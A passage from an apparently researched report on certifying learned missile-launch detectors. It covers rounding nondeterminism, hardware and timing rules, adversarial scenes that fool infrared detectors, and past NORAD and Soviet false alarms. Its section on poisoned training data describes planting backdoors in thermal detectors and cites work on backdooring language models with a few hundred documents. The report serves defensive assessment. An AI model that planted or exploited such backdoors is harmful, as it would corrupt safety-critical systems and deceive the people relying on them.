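Most rounding differences in a network are tiny, but a detector turns its score into a yes or no at a threshold, so even a tiny difference can change the answer. Suppose it reports a launch when the score is above 0.5, and its last step adds 0.5, 0.00000002 and 0.00000002. The next number above 0.5 that the computer can store is about 0.50000006.

1. If the computer adds the small numbers to 0.5 one at a time, each sum is closer to 0.5 than to 0.50000006 and rounds back to 0.5. The detector reports nothing.
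2. If the computer adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 0.00000004. Adding that to 0.5 gives a sum closer to 0.50000006, so the score rounds up and the detector reports a launch.

Several things can change the order of addition. Parallel processors split a long sum into parts, and some programs add the parts in whatever order they finish. Software libraries also contain several versions of each operation, called *kernels*, and choose among them according to the chip and the size of the job. Some software times the kernels on the machine and keeps the fastest, as Cima and colleagues describe, so a restart could change which kernel is used.

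### When the workload affects the answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, found that large language models' outputs for the same input vary mainly because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the kernels split up their sums. A common explanation is the race between parallel processors, but the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations at once.

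The company gave a language model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two continuations were presumably almost tied, so a rounding difference could change which one the model chose, just as it can change whether a score crosses a detection threshold. With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

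This reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20 percent. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the company improved it. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) measured 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but about 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

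Newer methods try to keep the fast kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the kernels add numbers in a consistent order. *Detent* (2026) holds constant the information the software uses to choose a kernel, and reports near-normal speed.

A launch detector should need less of this than a chatbot, because a satellite sends images of a known size at a known rate. Engineers can process one image at a time or fill every batch to the same size. The risk is greater if the detector examines small patches around bright spots, since the number of patches then varies with the number of bright spots. A mass attack could produce larger batches than any in peacetime, and the detector would then add its numbers in an untested order.

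### Agreement between machines

A neural network that gives repeatable results on one computer may give different results on another. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), two generations of GPU are not guaranteed to use the same kernel. Their specialised matrix circuits also round differently, in ways the manufacturer doesn't officially document. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the guarantee of determinism in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, is limited to one release on one platform. Two warning centres with different generations of GPU could therefore disagree about a borderline launch even if they ran the same network.

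In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) measured differences in inference outputs on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers. They ran a 12-layer image classifier on 1,000 small photographs. All four boards gave identical outputs when they used the same kind of software backend. When the researchers changed the backend on a single board, all 1,000 outputs changed slightly, but none of the final labels changed.

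The two backends' outputs typically agreed to about one part in 30,000. Suppose a launch detector's scores varied by that much and were spread evenly between 0 and 1. At one image a second, the two backends would put several hundred images a year on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold. Real scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes such disagreements rarer, and a system that waits for several images before reporting would filter out some of those that remain. But a test of 1,000 images is too small to show that they never happen. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also cite earlier work in which specially constructed images received different labels on different processors.

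They fixed this by converting the network to 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the space available. The converted classifier gave identical outputs on every board and backend. Two larger networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, also matched exactly on two different chips for 500 photographs each. On the faster chip, the integer versions ran 2.7 and 5 times as fast as the originals.

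But the integer versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 labeled 8 percent and 6.8 percent of the photographs, respectively, differently from the originals. These networks choose among 1,000 labels. A detector has only two, so its labels would probably change less often. Developers would still have to verify the converted detector again, as EASA's guidance requires.

Integer arithmetic doesn't guarantee identical results on every chip either. One instruction on Intel-type processors adds two products and caps the total at 32,767, so 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 gives 32,767 instead of 36,900. The result then depends on which products the software pairs, so the order matters again. Newer Intel-type chips have an instruction that avoids this.

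### Calculating the longest possible run

A detector that always gives the same answer for the same input may still vary in how long it takes. Engineers therefore look for its *worst-case execution time*, an upper limit on how long the program can take on a particular processor. Timing many runs isn't enough, because the slowest case may not occur during the test.

Frozen networks suit timing analysis well, since the usual kinds repeat the same loops the same number of times for every image. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that turns a trained network into C code simple enough for the timing tool OTAWA to analyse. The code's results are very close to those of the training software, but not necessarily identical. An earlier approach, in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), also generated C code but ran it on Patmos, a processor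 designed to make worst-case times easy to calculate.

Code for a single processor core can be slow. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, spread the work over four cores, following a schedule fixed in advance. Their test network resembled GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier:

| | One core | Four cores | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
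| Calculated limit, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8% |
| Calculated limit, parallel part only | 4.8 billion cycles | 2.6 billion cycles | 46% |

The overall saving was small because two early layers, which the schedule didn't divide among the cores, accounted for 83 percent of the single-core total. At a billion cycles a second, the four-core version could take almost 27 seconds per image, while the Defense Innovation Unit wanted its alert software to respond within five. A smaller network or a faster chip might meet that target, but the example shows how much speed engineers may have to give up to get a calculable limit on running time.

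OTAWA doesn't support the four-core chip on which the team ran the network, so they calculated the limits for a simpler one. The saving measured on the four-core chip was also 8 percent, but that doesn't validate the limits themselves. Cores that share memory can delay one another, and the team allowed for this with a safety margin instead of analysing it. In one of ten measurements on the four-core chip, one layer took far longer than in the other nine.

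### Aviation rules for processors

Such delays are the main concern of aviation's guidance on multicore processors. DO-178C doesn't cover them, according to Green Hills Software, a supplier of software for embedded computers. Regulators have since addressed them in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Neither document is mandatory. An applicant to EASA can propose another method but must show it is equally safe.

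Under the guidance, developers are to document the processor's settings and determine whether it keeps the programs' running times and memory separate. The guidance also assumes that each program stays on the core assigned to it at start-up. ACETONE's fixed schedule fits that assumption well, but a GPU constantly assigns small pieces of work to whichever processing units are free.

A second set of rules, EASA's AMC 20-152A, covers complex electronic hardware. Developers who buy a chip need its manuals and a list of its known faults, and must show that it suits the job. In an appendix to the report by Cima and colleagues, Daedalean explains why it found this so difficult for GPUs:

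- *Secrecy.* Manufacturers treat the way a GPU schedules its work as a trade secret. Daedalean signed confidentiality agreements and still couldn't get enough information.
- *Hidden software.* One AMD chip contains about 650 kilobytes of built-in code that controls its power and scheduling, and outsiders can't review it.
- *Variable timing.* GPUs change speed with temperature and voltage. Manufacturers also disable faulty areas of some chips before sale, so two units of the same model may route data differently and take different times.
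- *Short product lives.* Manufacturers replace designs within a few years, often without publishing their faults, while aircraft stay in service for decades.

Daedalean didn't rule out certifying GPUs. A GPU's processing units mostly run the same small program, called a kernel, on different data, which makes timing easier to analyse, and developers can choose the kernels in advance. But Daedalean wrote the appendix in 2021 to explain why it had chosen another kind of chip, so the appendix is partly a defence of the company's own design. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, support the appendix in more recent work, where they state that aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

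Choosing kernels in advance would also matter under the U.S. Air Force manual on nuclear weapon software. The manual does not allow just-in-time compilation or settings that depend on run-time conditions, and it bars non-deterministic execution in some safety functions.

Daedalean prefers *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Its products needed 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each camera, more than ordinary processors with certification evidence could provide.

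| Hardware | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | Some models come with certification evidence | Too slow for large image networks |
| GPU | Fast, with mature software | Secret design and unpredictable timing |
| FPGA | Engineers can inspect the circuits and control memory use | Developers must design and verify the circuits |
| Custom chip | Can be more efficient than an FPGA | High initial cost, and the circuits can't change later |

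Developers still have to check software when they run a neural network on an FPGA. Engineers usually give the FPGA a small set of instructions suited to neural networks, then use a compiler to translate the network into them. They have to verify the compiler's output as well as the circuits. The Air Force manual treats programmable logic as software, so developers couldn't avoid its requirements by building a network into a chip.

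### Satellites and ground stations

The best choice of hardware depends on where the detector runs. A satellite has limited power, and its sensor produces images at a steady rate. Nobody can replace its computer after launch, so the hardware stays the same for years. An FPGA running an integer network suits those conditions, and engineers can keep an identical computer on the ground for tests. Radiation can change bits in the satellite's memory, including those that store the network's weights, so the computer has to check its stored data regularly.

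Power and replacement parts are easier to obtain on the ground, so a warning centre can use GPUs. But it receives data from several satellites and updates its software more often, which makes the order of addition harder to control. Cima and colleagues suggest that ground systems with lower requirements might use the same hardware and software for training and operation. That would remove the differences that conversion introduces. However, putting the computers on the ground doesn't by itself lower the requirements for missile warning.

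Onboard processing makes investigations harder in another way. If one of the new low-orbit satellites discards an image after finding nothing in it, engineers can't process it again to check whether the detector missed a launch. They would need the satellite to store its raw images for a while, or at least to send down a sample.

### Replay, audit and regression tests

On a repeatable system, investigators who have the original images can replay a false alarm and get exactly the same score. They can then change one thing at a time, such as masking the edge of a bright cloud, to find out what caused the alarm. On a system that isn't repeatable, a borderline false alarm might disappear when they reran the images, and they couldn't tell whether a repair had worked.

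Replaying an inference requires a record of the exact weights, software, kernels, batch size and hardware. The record has to show what ran, which may differ from what was requested. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that one program accepted their request for a particular backend but used another without warning. As a result, they had been comparing a backend with itself and had to exclude those results.

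Exactly repeatable results also make audits simpler. If the model, software and device stay fixed, a checker can rerun an input once and look for an identical answer, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. A certifier could use this to check that a warning centre was running the approved detector. Any difference would need an explanation, but a match on a sample of images wouldn't prove that the running detector matched the approved one on all others.

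In a *regression test*, engineers run old inputs through updated software to check whether the outputs change. If every score in a large archive stays the same after a driver update, they have good grounds for keeping the earlier test evidence. This could save a lot of work in a programme that updates its software as often as FORGE. The test helps less after retraining, because almost every score will change and engineers have to judge whether the new answers are better.

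Repeatability doesn't make a detector more likely to be right about an image it hasn't seen. Ten matched computers running the two-neuron detector from the discussion of DO-178C would all miss the same very bright missile. Engineers could reproduce the error and confirm that they had fixed it, but only after a radar or another detector had revealed the missile.

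## Deliberate deception and the standards' assumptions about failure

Repeatability also helps an opponent. A scene that deceives a repeatable detector once will deceive it again, on every matched computer. Safety standards deal mainly with accidents, such as worn parts, programmers' mistakes and sunlight at an awkward angle, but the countries that a missile warning system monitors might want it to fail.

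An opponent could break into the system's computers, tamper with the detector's training data, or put a misleading scene in front of the sensor. The rules on hostile action deal mostly with break-ins. They largely exclude misleading scenes because the sensor and the code still work as designed.

### What the rules say about hostile action

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 comes closest to covering a false scene. It requires developers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" when they analyse hazards, which plainly include decoys. But it sets no further requirements for dealing with them. It refers readers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, and calls for protective measures if a *cybersecurity* assessment finds a foreseeable risk. The final text of Part 2 takes the same approach.

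Civil aviation has separate security standards, DO-326A and DO-356A. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* asks applicants to assess the threat of "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", and the FAA proposed a similar requirement in 2024. Jones Day's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024) quotes the FAA's definition, which covers unauthorised access to information or aircraft interfaces, and their disruption, modification or destruction. DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, uses almost the same words in *Cyber Security*. Someone who sets off a decoy in view of a camera gains no such access. A lens could arguably count as an interface, but the word "electronic" suggests that decoys aren't covered.

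The industry has noticed part of the gap. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) warned that existing guidance offered no protection against poisoned training data. It also noted that ground software developed under DO-278A has no equivalent of DO-326A, which matters because missile warning does much of its processing on the ground. The association urged the committees writing the machine learning standard to cover deliberate attacks in the first edition, but the draft still omits information security.

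Nuclear plants in the United States follow separate NRC rules on cyber attack. A false scene is less of a worry there, because an opponent would have to get past the guards to reach the sensors. A missile warning satellite has to look at the opponent's own territory, where the opponent could more easily stage a false scene.

The U.S. Air Force manual calls the service's cross-check analysis "unique in its concern for malicious intent". The team doing the analysis looks for sabotage in the software and guards its own work against it. Because the manual counts data files as software, a poisoned network would fall within the team's remit. The manual requires test data that represent operational use, but it does not require scenes designed to deceive.

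| Rules | Break-in or altered code | Poisoned training data | False scene shown to an intact system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third-edition draft | Hazard analysis, then IEC 62443 | Hazard analysis | Hazard analysis only |
| DO-326A and DO-356A | Covered | No specific protection | Apparently not covered |
| NRC cyber rules | Covered | Perhaps, as a form of cyber attack | Apparently not covered |
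| Air Force cross-check | Covered | Covered in principle, as sabotage | Not covered |

### Failure rates when an opponent chooses the scene

A frozen detector gets each possible scene either right or wrong. Its failure rate is the total probability of the scenes it gets wrong:

failure rate = Σ *p*(*s*) × *w*(*s*)

The probability that scene *s* occurs is *p*(*s*), and *w*(*s*) is 1 if the detector gets that scene wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Testing estimates the sum of *p*(*s*)*w*(*s*) over all scenes using the probabilities with which scenes occur naturally, but an opponent who chooses the scene replaces those probabilities.

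Suppose a detector is wrong on one natural scene in 10,000. An opponent who knows a scene it gets wrong, and can reproduce that scene nine times out of ten, raises the failure rate from 0.0001 to 0.9, a 9,000-fold increase, without changing the detector.

The opponent has to find such a scene first. With a copy of the detector, this could be as simple as running natural scenes through it until one fails, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the "test set attack". The chance of finding at least one error in *k* scenes is

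1 − 0.9999^*k*

If a detector errs on one scene in 10,000, an attacker trying scenes at random has a 63 percent chance of finding an error within 10,000 scenes and a 95 percent chance within 30,000. By the rule of three, an assessor also needs 30,000 scenes without an error to support a claim of one in 10,000. Finding an error therefore takes about as many scenes as certifying the detector, and a computer that processed 1,000 scenes a second would finish in 30 seconds. Reducing the error rate to one in 100 million would extend the search to three and a half days. Cleverer searches are faster, and Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker reliably found errors in a model that was wrong less than once in 100 million tries.

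Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others about how much the number of errors matters. He thinks security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. That view favours a secret detector, since an opponent without a copy can't search it for errors directly. The opponent could build an imitation and search that instead, but would then depend on the two detectors making the same mistakes.

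Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that opponents can also deceive conventional software and people. Deception would also make a failure rate meaningless for a detector with hand-written rules, though engineers could at least examine the rules to find scenes that it would misjudge.

### Experiments on infrared detectors

Researchers have been deceiving infrared detectors with physical objects since at least 2021. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021), people carried a board of small bulbs, which reduced a detector's average precision by 34 percent. Average precision is a combined measure of misses and false alarms. A blank board of the same size reduced it by 15 percent, so much of the effect came from covering the person.

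Later attacks are stronger, but their success depends heavily on the detection threshold. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer to design a shape to hide a person from a detector, then cut it out of heat-blocking material. A person carried it while walking towards the camera. The table gives the share of attempts in which the detector's confidence stayed below the threshold, so it reported nobody.

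| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the detector still found the person about nine times in ten. Earlier attacks depended more on the threshold. One succeeded 95 percent of the time against a threshold of 0.8 but only 10 percent against 0.6. A defender can make some attacks less effective by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. In missile warning, an opponent might be content with either missed detections or false alarms.

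Surroundings also affect how well deception works. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used patches that change how strongly parts of a person's clothing appear to radiate heat. Their general-purpose patch hid people in 94 percent of indoor images taken from 2 to 8 metres. Outdoors, it succeeded 82 percent of the time in front of vegetation and 53 percent in front of buildings. Fixed patches tailored to each background reached 91 and 80 percent, and an electrically controlled patch that could switch patterns reached 82 and 56 percent.

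Chen and colleagues also used digitally altered images to test whether the attack worked on other detectors. It succeeded 81 percent of the time on YOLOv5, the main target, and 86 percent on RetinaNet, but only 24 percent on YOLOv8. Keeping a detector's design secret may therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which detector the opponent used to develop the attack.

### Poisoned training data

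An opponent who can alter the training data can plant a mistake in the model instead of searching for one. In *Physical Backdoor* (2024), Yin, Lou and colleagues planted a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in detectors for thermal cameras. They added a patch of a chosen temperature to some of the training images and changed the labels to match the mistake they wanted. The trained detector then misidentified cars that carried the patch.

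The attack worked 53 percent of the time with 1 percent of the images poisoned, 85 percent with 2 percent poisoned and 92.5 percent with 5 percent poisoned. At all three levels, accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about one percentage point of the original, so normal testing would hardly have revealed the attack. In trials in a parking lot and at a traffic intersection, with a heated sign as the trigger, the attack succeeded up to 98 percent of the time. Those trials used fewer than 1,300 images per set-up, so they show that the attack can work with real cameras but not that it would work in a wide range of conditions.

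Yin and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by deleting suspect neurons from the network. This cut the attack's success rate to 63 percent, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary cars from 82 to 43 percent. A standard tool for finding backdoors did not detect this one.

A larger data set may not protect against poisoning. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, and that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Nobody has shown that this holds for infrared detectors. If it does, adding millions of clean images would not stop a few hundred poisoned ones from planting a backdoor.

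Getting bad examples into public data is cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 percent of a large collection of web images, though it reported no known real attacks of this kind. Missile warning data come from the military's own satellites, so an opponent can't poison them this way. It could still tamper with the detector's training if developers start from a network that someone else trained, or buy simulated launches from a contractor. The opponent also supplies some of the real examples by testing missiles, so it decides which of its launches the detector can learn from, although it can't change their labels.

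EASA's checks on the origin and labels of data would catch some poisoning, but the Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison would not detect a poisoned network.

### From street cameras to satellites

No public experiment is known to have deceived a learned missile-plume detector. The attacks on pedestrian detectors would transfer poorly. They work by changing the shape of a person who fills many pixels, but a plume seen from 36,000 kilometres is a spot a few pixels wide. The patches also change how a surface radiates, and a plume is hot gas with no solid surface. Chen and colleagues designed their patches for long-wave infrared and say the design does not cover the mid-wave band, where satellites look for very hot objects.

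Some detectors are more similar to a launch detector, but research on them concerns natural difficulties more than hostile ones. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes networks smaller than a megabyte that run on board a satellite and find fires in mid-wave images. *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (2023) studies detectors of small, distant targets when the images are degraded. "Adversarial" in its title refers to a training method that looks for the most harmful kinds of degradation, not to an enemy who plans an attack.

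Poisoning would probably transfer better to missile warning, because it exploits the training process rather than a pedestrian's appearance. The argument about failure rates transfers completely, because it doesn't depend on the sensor.

### Physical limits and second sensors

A missile launch is physically hard to fake. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models an intercontinental missile's plume as 100,000 times brighter in infrared than the body of an SR-71, a very fast and hot aircraft, and a million times brighter than a civilian jet. At a sensor in geostationary orbit, the plume's signal is 780,000 times the noise. A decoy would have to be about that bright and climb like a rocket, which rules out most fires and flares. However, an opponent with rockets can produce a genuine plume without launching an attack, so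 physics does less to prevent a faked attack than a faked launch.

By the same numbers, a large missile seems hard to hide, because an opponent would have to block 99.999 percent of the plume's light to make it as faint as the SR-71. But the model compares the plume only with sensor noise, and a plume is harder to detect against sunlit cloud. A bright plume also doesn't guarantee that a network will detect it, as the two-neuron detector showed, and an opponent would need to block less light to hide a fainter missile.

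Requiring confirmation from a second type of sensor also makes it harder for an opponent to cause a false alarm, because they have to deceive an infrared satellite and a radar at the same time, with objects in consistent places. It does not protect against misses, because the opponent has to hide from only one of the sensors.

A learned radar detector would have weaknesses of its own. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that caused both false alarms and missed detections in networks that detect objects in radar images. Early-warning radars track objects in flight and don't image the ground, so the attack may not work on them. It still undermines the assumption that errors in the two channels are independent, because an opponent can plan for them to coincide.

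### Certificates and adversarial testing

*Robustness certificates* include the solvers' proofs that small changes to an image can't alter a network's answer. *Randomised smoothing* works on larger networks by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the majority answer. With two possible answers, noise of standard deviation *σ*, and a fraction *p* of the copies giving the winning answer, the majority can't change unless someone alters the image by more than

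*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and *R* is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Suppose *σ* is 10 brightness levels and the model classifies 99 percent of the copies as "launch". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and *R* is about 23. In a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the certificate covers a change of 23 levels in one pixel, or about 1.5 levels in every pixel, on a scale of 4,096 levels. Thin cloud could exceed this limit too. Engineers must also estimate *p* from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

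Gilmer and colleagues object to the premise behind such limits. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and found none. Knocking over a stop sign, for example, is an easier way to make a self-driving car miss it than altering it subtly. Someone trying to deceive a warning system likewise needs a physically possible scene, but has no reason to keep it close to one the defenders have recorded. Certificates are still better evidence than a report that known attacks failed, because a valid proof can't overstate a defence's strength the way such a report can. Researchers later showed that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

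Other defences train the model on attacked images. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) does this for infrared detectors using the physics of heat. Such training often makes a model slightly worse on ordinary images. In an image-recognition example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one hardened model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Almost none of a warning satellite's images come from an attack, but those few matter far more than the rest, so a simple average over all images is the wrong way to choose a model.

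A defence may also work only against the attack it was designed for. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that existing defences failed against a new attack, then proposed a detection method that scored up to 99 percent on a combined measure of misses and false alarms. That method was specific to the new attack, and an opponent could use a different one.

*Adversarial testing* uses an opponent's methods to find faults before the opponent does. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a program to predict where simulated drivers and walking robots would fail, and tested them there. This method found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer trials than random testing. The Air Force's independent cross-check teams would be well suited to test a launch detector this way.

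Such tests produce a list of failures, which engineers can fix, but not a failure rate to compare with a SIL target. If the testers find no failures, the detector may be sound or they may have searched in the wrong places. An opponent can also study a detector that is already in service and adapt to it. Frequent retraining would make the opponent's knowledge go out of date sooner, but each new version would need its own evidence for certification.

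## What past false warnings show about the standards

Missile warning systems have also raised false alarms without any enemy action, and three of the best documented occurred between 1979 and 1983. In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. In June 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages to other command centres. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported sunlight, probably reflected from clouds, as missile launches.

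Today's standards deal well with the causes of the two American alarms. They do much less about the cause of the Soviet alarm, which most resembles the mistake a learned detector would be likely to make.

### A simulated attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a test attack scenario had accidentally entered the live warning display. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Some of their data went straight to other command centres, where officers noticed the contradiction within a minute.

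Press reports blamed someone at NORAD for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which presents declassified documents on the alarms, calls that a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was testing the 427M system, the computers that processed NORAD's warning data, and the software's output somehow reached the live display. Nobody could reproduce the failure. Four months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

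The trigger is therefore unknown, but a configuration error made the alarm possible. NORAD was testing software on computers connected to the live system. It had already asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

IEC 61508 addresses this kind of error. Clause 7.4.2 of its software part (2010 edition) requires developers to treat all of a system's software as safety-related unless the design prevents failures in other functions from affecting the safety functions. DO-178C has similar provisions on *partitioning*, or keeping programs that share a computer from altering each other's data. For NORAD, only the separation would have helped, because test software developed to the highest standard would still have produced a convincing simulated attack.

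NORAD at first banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination. It then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). An authority that could withhold certification might have forced NORAD to build the centre before the alarm rather than after it.

Similar mistakes happened at other sites, although Brown called the alarm a "freak incident". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that in March 1980 a new radar, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a Soviet commander who ran a radar site's computer in training mode in January 1978 to show a visiting official how it worked, without telling headquarters. The resulting alarm of an attack from China reached the General Staff.

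A learned detector would create more opportunities for this error because its engineers would want to replay old launches through each new version and run new versions in shadow mode. Both practices bring recorded or experimental output close to the live system.

### A faulty chip and an empty attack message

NORAD constantly sent messages to three other American command posts to check that the lines worked. US senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a chip in the device that assembled the messages began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then more, then none. Three days later engineers ran the system in the same configuration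 to find the fault, and caused a second false alarm.

Investigators from the contractor Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip had failed. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, so the fault was probably intermittent.

A failing chip is a random hardware failure, which designers have to expect, but the design around it had systematic faults. One wrong digit could turn a routine message into an attack warning, and nothing checked that the messages leaving NORAD matched what its computers had calculated. GAO blamed "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages" as well as the chip.

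Clause 7.4.11 of IEC 61508's Part 2 covers this problem by requiring developers to estimate how often communication will fail, allowing for corrupted messages and for messages mistaken for something else.

NORAD's remedies included a *cyclic redundancy check*, which works much like taking a remainder in division. Suppose the sender writes two missile counts as a single number, 000000, divides it by 97 and sends the remainder, 0, with the message. If the chip changes the number to 002000, the receiver gets a remainder of 60 instead and rejects the message. Real checks do a similar calculation in binary. A 16-bit check misses about one in 65,536 randomly corrupted messages, so if a chip corrupted 100 messages, the chance of one getting through would be about 1 in 655.

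The check works only if the sender calculates the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part. If the device had calculated it after inserting the 2s, the wrong number would have passed the check. NORAD therefore added programs that tracked each message throughout its preparation. It also replaced the empty attack messages with ordinary test messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to other command posts, which they could not see before.

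Good traceability would not have prevented this alarm. Hart and Goldwater report that an audit of the 427M software, still under way in October 1980, had preliminarily found good traceability from requirements to tests. But code that tests the lines with empty attack messages can trace perfectly to a requirement to do so. Finding the fault required asking what would happen if one digit changed, which is a job for the hazard analysis.

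These protections would serve a learned detector's messages equally well. They would also deliver a mistaken launch report as faithfully as a correct one.

### Sunlight on high cloud

The Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a missile's plume would appear against space instead of the Earth. On 26 September 1983, the system reported a launch from the United States, followed by several more.

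According to Podvig, a computer algorithm generated the alarm from the satellite's data. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. The satellites also sent operators a visual image, which did not confirm a launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. A commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

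Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a best guess at the lighting during the alarm. The satellite, a missile base in Montana and the Sun were in line, so high clouds over the base could have acted as mirrors, sending far more sunlight into the sensor than clouds normally do. The designers had chosen the shallow angle partly to reduce unwanted sunlight, but in this case it would have made the reflection stronger. Forden and colleagues did not confirm that there were high clouds that day.

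The alarm was most likely a systematic failure in conditions that the design did not allow for. The software may instead have broken its own specification, in which case ordinary testing might have caught the fault, but a gap in the design is more likely because the crew could not find a malfunction.

The designers had considered that sunlight might hide a launch. In an earlier history of the satellites, Podvig explains that several of them watched the same area at once, partly so that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds wouldn't blind them all. But the designers apparently did not protect the software against a reflection that looked like a launch.

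The relevant rule today, clause 7.4 of IEC 61508's Part 1, requires developers to identify hazards in all "reasonably foreseeable" circumstances. It would have helped only if someone had foreseen this one. Carmakers have a standard aimed more directly at such failures, ISO 21448, but it is not part of any of the four regimes. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

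EASA's guidance on operational design domains might have helped more, since a list of lighting conditions could have included this alignment. But the alarm apparently required a particular satellite position, Sun angle, missile field and type of cloud all at once, so testing every pair of conditions, as EASA suggests, could have missed the combination. Operating experience would also have helped little, because this was the first autumn equinox since the Soviet military formally accepted the system in December 1982.

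In 1984 the Soviet Union added a satellite in geostationary orbit that watched the same missile fields from another direction. Forden and colleagues think the alarm prompted this, since a reflection that dazzled one satellite would not reach the other. The new satellite also provided continuous backup if other satellites failed, so the alarm may not have been the only reason for it. Engineers later changed the system's hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

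### Where the error enters

| False alarm | Kind of failure | Requirement that addresses it | Did the sensor data look like an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Configuration error | Separation of safety functions from other software (IEC 61508 Part 3, clause 7.4.2, and DO-178C on partitioning) | No |
| June 1980 | Random hardware failure with inadequate message checking | Protection of data communication (IEC 61508 Part 2, clause 7.4.11) | No |
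| September 1983 | Systematic failure in conditions the design did not allow for | Hazard analysis (IEC 61508 Part 1, clause 7.4) and EASA's guidance on operational design domains | Yes, to the software |

In the two American cases, the sensors worked correctly and the error entered later. Anyone who compared NORAD's output with the sensor data could see that something was wrong, and engineers could write a precise rule against each fault. One rule would keep test data out of the live system, and the other would require the message sent to match the message calculated.

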